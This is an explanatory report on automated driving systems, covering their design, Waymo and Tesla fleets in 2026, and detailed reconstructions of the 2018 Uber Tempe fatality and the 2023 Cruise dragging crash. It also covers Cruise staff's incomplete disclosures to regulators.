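# Known limits of AI driving systems and the early warnings of a safety problem

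## How AI driving systems work and where they are used

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole task of driving a road vehicle within set limits, with no human driver. Driver assistance can look much the same from outside the car, but it steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains the driver. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, use an ADS. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners switch on in their own cars, is driver assistance. Waymo, the oldest of today's large programs, began as a Google project in 2009. Both kinds of system now cover enough distance on public roads that regulators and accident investigators have documented how they fail.

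SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for safety. Up to Level 2, a human must watch the road at all times, even when the car seems not to need it. From Level 3 upward, the system is an automated driving system (ADS) and monitors the road itself. A Level 3 system may still require a person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi's, must drive without human help within its limits, so the car can travel empty. Level 5 would have no such limits. An empty taxi has no one to brake if the system misses a red light, as an attentive driver could in a Level 2 car.

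Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a developer designs the system to drive. For example, Tesla's first taxi service in Austin, Texas, kept below 40 miles per hour, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk by the company's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025). A vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip, perhaps because a sensor has failed or the road ahead is flooded, should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. The location matters because stopping on a railway crossing is more dangerous than stopping at a quiet curb. The vehicle may also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it advice or information, such as which way around a blocked lane is open, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. That person can also make mistakes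 or receive too many requests at once.

### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose a driverless car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The classical design handles this in stages. Newer systems merge some of these stages but still do the same jobs.

An AI driving system starts with data from its sensors. Cameras provide images, lidar times laser pulses to measure distance and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar measures distances and speeds. Problems at this stage usually occur when glare, dirt, heavy rain or an obstacle such as a van keeps the sensors from detecting something. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "The AI can only make sense of what it sees."

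Perception turns the raw data into a description of the scene that gives each object's type, position and speed, plus the lanes and the state of any traffic lights. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's software locates each object in space by matching lidar measurements to camera pixels. Perception can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong place or category. It can also be late. When only a pedestrian's foot and shoulder show beyond the van, software that needs several more images to report the pedestrian loses time the car may need to react. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" in a nearly identical situation.

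Prediction estimates what each object on the list might do next and how likely each possibility is. The pedestrian, for example, may keep walking, stop at the edge of the van or turn back. The typical error is to misjudge intent. Elluswamy showed two clips of Tesla's software responding to birds. In one, chickens were crossing the road, and the car waited for the last of them. In the other, geese were standing still, and the car backed up and went around them. Software that confused the two situations could respond wrongly even if it had located every bird correctly.

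The planner takes the objects and their likely paths and produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each moment of the next few seconds. For the pedestrian, it has to compare braking with swerving, which may lead into oncoming traffic. A planner can make the car brake too late, or brake so readily for harmless things that the vehicle behind runs into it. It can also make the car pass the van too fast to stop if someone steps out from behind it.

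The control stage converts the planned trajectory into steering angle, brake pressure and motor torque. Its errors come from the physical behavior of the car and the road, as when a wet road gives less grip than planned for or the brakes respond a little slowly.

Errors in one stage carry into the next. If perception wrongly reports an empty road, the planner will plan for an empty road and the controller will carry out that plan. Information about uncertainty can also be lost between stages. If perception estimates a 40 percent chance that a person is present but passes on only a yes or a no, the planner cannot slow down slightly as a precaution. Elluswamy gave this as one reason for abandoning the classical design, calling the link between perception and planning "very lossy".

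A real case very similar to this example occurred on January 23, 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. During morning drop-off, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo's own model put the impact speed at 14 mph for a human driver facing the same scene, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

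That comparison seems to concern the reaction once the child was in view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before that, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Under steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. The published speeds are rounded, so this figure is approximate. Still, if the planner had chosen a speed perhaps two miles per hour lower, the car, braking equally hard from the same spot, would probably not have touched the child.

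### Separate modules and end-to-end training

In the classical design, engineers build each stage separately and write much of it by hand. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British developer Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that this was the standard approach when the company started in 2017. Wayve set out to replace all the stages with one neural network, and Tesla has since taken the same approach. Its network takes in camera video and other sensor data and produces the next steering and acceleration, without first making an explicit list of vehicles or road edges. The training is called "end to end" because it adjusts every part of the network in response to an error in the final action.

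This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down what good driving is. Elluswamy gives the example of a puddle on a two-way road. It may be sensible to steer around it through the empty oncoming lane, but a programmer would struggle to write code that weighs the splashing against the risk of a head-on crash. Deciding when to start braking for an obstacle is similarly hard to code, because the right answer varies with speed and with what passengers find comfortable.

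A single network is harder to inspect than a modular system. After a near miss with the pedestrian and the van, engineers with a modular system can check what passed between the stages, including whether the pedestrian was on the object list and whether the prediction had them walking into the lane. They can also test each module alone before any car drives. These checks don't guarantee that the modules work together, and a hand-designed interface may discard the detail that mattered. A single network doesn't produce an object list unless someone requests one, and Elluswamy grants that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug". Tesla's engineers can prompt the same network for a three-dimensional map of occupied space, for traffic lights, or for an explanation in plain language. These outputs are useful clues, but Elluswamy describes them as auxiliary to the control actions. In principle,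 one output could show the pedestrian correctly while the network's braking depended on something else.

Waymo's system falls between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components. The first fuses sensor data and reacts quickly. The second, a model that handles images and language together, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. The third uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and propose trajectories. Waymo trains all three end to end. Its researcher Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that this term describes a way of training and leaves the architecture open. The components exchange readable objects, which engineers can check, and embeddings, which are opaque strings of numbers whose meaning emerges in training.

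A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This should catch a plan to drive into a pedestrian the system has detected, but it is less clear whether it would catch a plan to drive into one the system has missed. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the component that proposes trajectories also supplies signals for validating them.

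Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. The claim deserves some weight because Waymo has tried such systems, but the company has a long head start and so also has an interest in arguing that there is no shortcut. Understanding AI says both camps probably exaggerate the difference, and notes that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly pure design includes a "safety expert sub-system".

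### Rare situations, maps and sensors

Software that learns from examples does best in situations that appear often in its training data, and most driving is uneventful. According to Elluswamy, thirty seconds of video from a Tesla's cameras, with the route and speed data, can come to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that a network processes. The output is roughly two tokens, for steering and acceleration. With so much input and so little output, a network can easily learn accidental patterns that gave the right answer in training. For instance, if nearly every pedestrian in the training data entered the road at a crosswalk, the network may have learned to respond partly to the crosswalk, and there is no crosswalk near the parked van.

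Developers therefore search for rare events. Tesla sets triggers in its customers' cars that save unusual scenes. Tesla and Waymo also use closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated traffic responds to what the software does. In a replayed recording, the other cars move as they originally did, whatever the software does. Elluswamy showed an old failure in which a Tesla had passed too close to a pedestrian emerging from behind a car. In the simulated rerun, newer software began moving aside much earlier. The rerun is good evidence that the newer software handles that scene better, but weaker evidence about how it will handle other scenes. Waymo concedes that driving without a human reveals situations that simulation and supervised testing may hide, so some failures will first appear in service.

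Rare situations become more pressing as fleets grow. Waymo's fleet was driving 6 million driverless miles a week by late November 2026, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles would come up about six times a week, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years.

Detailed maps can mark a school or a crosswalk before any camera has it in view. Waymo uses its maps as one more input alongside its sensors. They are most useful in poor visibility, and they let the onboard computer devote more of its processing to whatever is new. A map can also be out of date, and the car then has to rely on its sensors instead. Tesla uses no such maps, and no lidar or radar.

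Some developers combine several types of sensor because each type fails in different conditions. Cameras capture signs and colors but work poorly in fog and dust. Radar penetrates both, and lidar provides precise geometry. Waymo told Axios that visibility in its training work was far better with all three than with any of them removed. Tesla is betting that cameras and enough data will be sufficient, using hardware already installed in every car it sells. No combination of these sensors can reliably detect what is hidden behind a van.

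### Where these systems drive in late 2026

Waymo is the largest US operator. In September it opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to a report by the news site Semafor (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That is consistent with the recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo vehicles reported in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo says on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. The table lists those miles alongside Bloomberg's estimates of fleet size and service area, which Herger reproduced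 in September (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Estimated cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | over 500 | over 900 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | over 900 | over 310 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | over 200 | over 260 |

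Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Nearly half of its miles in the state had no passenger, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Several other companies run vehicles without drivers. Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Baidu, operates driverless taxis in Chinese cities, as do Pony.ai and WeRide. Aurora runs automated freight trucks on Texas highways.

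Tesla's service is smaller than Waymo's and growing fast, mostly in Texas and Florida. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated the fleet at 1,000 vehicles in October, and by early December a crowd-sourced tracker put it above 1,300. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported Tesla's September 3 announcement that it had passed one million miles with no safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. On December 2 Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included supervised driving, so the two figures may not be comparable. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla's taxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in the fall, though Waymo was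 still driving seven times as far nationally.

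## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself on a mapped test route. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software worked in separate stages, so its records show the output of the perception stage at each moment and the path the prediction stage then produced.

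### The last six seconds

The street was dry and lit. The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and well to the left of the car's lane. The table shows how the software represented her from then on, based on data the NTSB recovered.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
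|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
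| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software assumed that the object was standing still. If the label stayed the same at the next reading, the software applied the usual goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane was normally to continue along that lane. Objects labeled "other" had no goal. None of these predictions had the pedestrian crossing the road.

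Yet the sensors had located her near the median, then entering the left lane, then partly in the car's lane. A line through those positions led into the car's path, whatever the object was. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, as if she would stay where she was. Three tenths of a second later, she had walked too far for that plan to work.

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, but even a correct label might not have saved her. Uber's design assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could infer a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labeling that person a pedestrian.

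### The delay before braking

When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second by design, a feature Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

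Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for nothing. That is a real danger when perception software is unreliable. Uber's second choice is harder to defend. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

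A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay, the best-known detail of the crash, would by itself have changed little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from her when the delay began. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching the permitted maximum took 1.4 seconds. That was longer than the time left, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. On that road the car could have braked at 0.92 g, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 meters if full braking came instantly, but real brakes can't quite do that. The system had already missed its best chance to avoid her several seconds earlier, in perception and prediction.

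Uber's setup also turned off the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both could detect pedestrians and might have intervened. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its system active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

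Volvo was judging its own product and assumed ideal sensors. It also specified the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, roughly the speed of the car. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, provided some independent support by repeating the scene on a closed course with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which would at least have given the operator a reason to look up.

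### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34 percent of the time it was moving looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. On the lap that ended in the crash, she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterward. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but its records show no interaction at that time.

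The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

Most of the contributing factors concerned Uber. It relied on the operator to catch whatever the software missed, but the NTSB found that the company had no effective way of keeping operators attentive. People get worse at watching a machine as it fails less often. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and it affects owners of driver-assistance cars as well as professional testers. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

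Until the fall of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

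Uber made these decisions to avoid radar interference, reduce false alarms and simplify the tablet. But each one made safety depend more on the operator, and Uber does not seem to have considered what would happen if she wasn't watching.

### Warnings before the crash

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that experience did not expose the problem in time. Yet operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and had left it to its operators. An operator who brakes for a pedestrian prevents a crash, but also hides what the software would have done, unless an engineer reviews the recording.

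On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and other executives and lawyers. Efrati disclosed the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February," Miller wrote, as quoted in the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." He described an Uber car that had driven several meters along a sidewalk, and a collision that was avoided only because another vehicle swerved. He said managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. Smart Cities Dive reported that, according to the email, operators had to take control every one to three miles.

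Miller also wrote that several operators did not appear to have been "properly vetted or trained" and that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions. He wanted Uber to cut its fleet by up to 85 percent, put a second person back in each car, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately.

Miller's account warrants some caution. Gizmodo reported that he sent the email just before leaving for another job, and by December he was working for a self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But he wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, noted that The Information, which published Efrati's story, had checked the claims with current and former Uber employees.

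Miller's damage figures are harder to reconcile with the official record. The NTSB, citing Uber's records, reported 37 crashes and incidents with the software driving between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller's "nearly every other day" would mean about a dozen in February alone. He may have been counting damage during manual driving, which the official figure excludes, or scrapes too minor for Uber to classify as incidents. The NTSB's report does not mention his email, so it doesn't explain the difference.

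It is also unclear what Uber did with the email in those five days. Testing continued, still with one operator per car. Uber later said that an internal safety review included the email's information, and The Information's sources said that discussion took place after Herzberg's death. Five days is a short time to reorganize a test program, but Uber could have paused testing in that time.

Uber had more time to act on another warning, which was direct evidence that its last safeguard, the operator, was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. There were probably more, since supervisors seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. During the same months, Uber took the second person out of the car.

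### What Uber changed and what regulators left alone

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. In May, Uber closed its Arizona operation, laying off about 300 people, and hired Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, to advise on safety culture, according to KQED. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor.

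The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority, so Volvo's factory-installed braking could stay on. The technical conflict that had justified turning it off took at most nine months to solve. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This result is reassuring only about this crash, which Uber's engineers knew in detail by then.

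Uber also created an independent safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. The cars improved slowly. Efrati later reported that another manager had emailed Uber's chief executive to say that the unit had failed to make meaningful progress and that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". By then Uber had spent five years and around $2.5 billion on the project. It later sold the unit to Aurora, which now runs automated trucks in Texas.

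The NTSB made six recommendations. The one to Uber was to finish building a safety management system, which means company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. The sources differ on when the NTSB closed it. Aurora (2021) published an interview with the NTSB's chairman in which it was already closed, with the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", but NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as April 2024. The same page lists another recommendation, closed in December 2020, that asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell every state about the crash and urge states to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests.

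The other four recommendations would have bound companies besides Uber, and all were still open in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. In two of them, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to evaluate what companies submitted. These self-assessments are summaries, much less detailed than a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers had reached no consensus on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest approach. The NTSB rates that response unacceptable and says that many of the voluntary reports lack meaningful safety or technical information.

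In the last two recommendations, the NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. The NTSB lists both as awaiting a response. In 2021 Arizona instead turned much of its 2018 executive order into law, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*, a page from the state's transportation department (ADOT). A company that wants to test with a safety driver now fills in an ADOT form, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, affirming that its vehicles comply with the law and that only trained people will operate them. The department promises to contact the company within 24 to 48 hours. ABC15 Arizona reported that Tesla submitted its self-certification on September 19, 2025, and had approval within days.

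## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a car in the next lane hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi had nobody on board, unlike Uber's test car, which had an employee at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes.

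Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports but redacted much of Exponent's as confidential. Koopman (2024) merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew engineering lessons that neither firm had been asked to provide.

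### Two impacts and a second movement

The taxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman then stepped into that crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are relative to the taxi's impact.

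| Seconds | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her |
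| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | The taxi drags her about 20 feet and stops again |

The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting her and fled afterward. That driver caused the first impact, which led to the second, but Cruise's software alone caused the dragging.

The taxi could have dragged the woman farther, because Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over. It stopped sooner because the software registered a vehicle fault when the left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person.

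### Why the taxi moved again

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly labeled her a pedestrian. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The taxi eventually braked because its sensors detected something in the road ahead, but the software could no longer connect it with the pedestrian it had been following. Uber's software had also lost a person's earlier positions shortly before a crash, though for a different reason.

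After the taxi hit her, a separate subsystem determined the car's response. It first used her tracked position from just before the impact to estimate which side of the car had hit her. By then the taxi's body hid most of her from its lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent toward the next lane, and the track placed her beside the car, so the subsystem classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but because this one appeared milder, the subsystem made the car pull over to the outermost lane.

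The system had the pedestrian's position wrong. Losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference at this stage, according to Exponent, because the subsystem treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong maneuver need not have moved it. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It seems that it would have stayed still if either the software had correctly identified the side of the impact or the map had been correct.

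Pulling over, one way of reaching a minimal risk condition, makes sense after a minor side collision because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. But with a person under the car, any movement is more dangerous than blocking the lane. Software can't choose a safe stop without information about what has just happened, and its sensors and tracking are least dependable during a collision. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until its software has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath. By that standard, the disappearance of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away was itself a reason not to move.

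Cruise had remote assistance workers in Arizona who could have helped. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), proposes that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait for remote confirmation before moving, even though this would block some traffic.

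Ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal this defect. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software in 950 vehicles, estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At that estimated rate, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have such a collision once every 12 days to four months.

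Simulation could have found the problem earlier, but only if someone had thought to include the scenario. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a crash. Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is plausible should not override methodical safety engineering. The engineers could have started the test with a person already under the car, which can happen in many ways, so they did not need to imagine this particular chain of events.

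### Whether earlier braking would have prevented the second impact

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman if it had braked at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was just as she landed in its lane. Koopman is therefore right that it was physically possible to stop in time, but software that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly. Cruise's software took about half a second, and the taxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. A human waiting for the same cue would have reacted even later, since Exponent estimates that drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard.

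The Nissan's collision was a better cue because it came 2.1 seconds before that deadline. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the second impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, although the confidential passages may contain a reason.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But adding these times is too pessimistic, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot than one that keeps its speed. By Exponent's own deadline, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds and braked fully could barely have stopped in time, while one who needed 3 seconds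 would have hit her before braking. Some drivers would have missed the Nissan's collision altogether because of glare or a view blocked by the windshield pillar.

Koopman's stronger point is about the seconds before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the person's safety. She then stood in traffic with the Nissan coming at her. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route, not with each other.

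An attentive driver who responded only to the Nissan's collision would probably still have hit the pedestrian, perhaps at a lower speed. A cautious driver who slowed down when she became stranded would have been farther back when she fell, and could well have stopped. It is unknown how many drivers are that cautious, and any comparison with a modeled human depends on the answer. There is no such disagreement about the dragging, since Exponent accepts that an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

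### Complaints before the crash

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Smart Cities Dive reported that complaints about stranded cars and erratic driving began almost immediately, along with accusations that the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, to impose safety requirements before allowing driverless services to expand. The commission approved the expansion in August 2023 after contentious hearings.

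A week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, injuring the taxi's passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to drive without a human, asked Cruise to reduce its operations. TechCrunch described the request as an immediate 50 percent cut in the fleet. Running fewer cars reduced the chances of a crash, but cars with the same software would still respond to a collision in the same way. By the fall, the DMV was discussing growth again, and its director was due at Cruise's offices the day after the pedestrian crash to talk about expanding the San Francisco fleet.

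These events showed that Cruise's cars handled unusual scenes badly and had nobody on board to take over, though not that a car might drive on with a person underneath. Koopman regards the repeated interference with emergency crews as ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. He is judging in hindsight, but the city had objected at the time.

Koopman suggests that complaints about cars blocking streets could also have pushed Cruise's designers to get the cars out of traffic quickly, even after a collision. This is conjecture, but it illustrates a danger in judging a fleet by one kind of complaint. A rule that clears lanes faster would have improved Cruise's record on blocked streets while making a crash like this one more harmful.

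### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company began briefing officials that day. Senior leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise for the whole crash and omitted the Nissan. They showed reporters a video that ended when the taxi hit the pedestrian. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian, though Cruise's leaders knew by then that this was misleading.

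Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting listed the car's second movement as the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it in the meeting, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete recording a few hours later.

The California DMV (2023) gave a harsher account in its suspension order, stating that the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees present told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video, but a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not determine whether they had. The dispute hardly affects the main failing, which is that Cruise did not tell the DMV in words that its car had dragged someone. Two employees said a colleague had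 been relieved that the department didn't ask. San Francisco's police, fire and transportation officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon, noticed the second movement and questioned Cruise about it.

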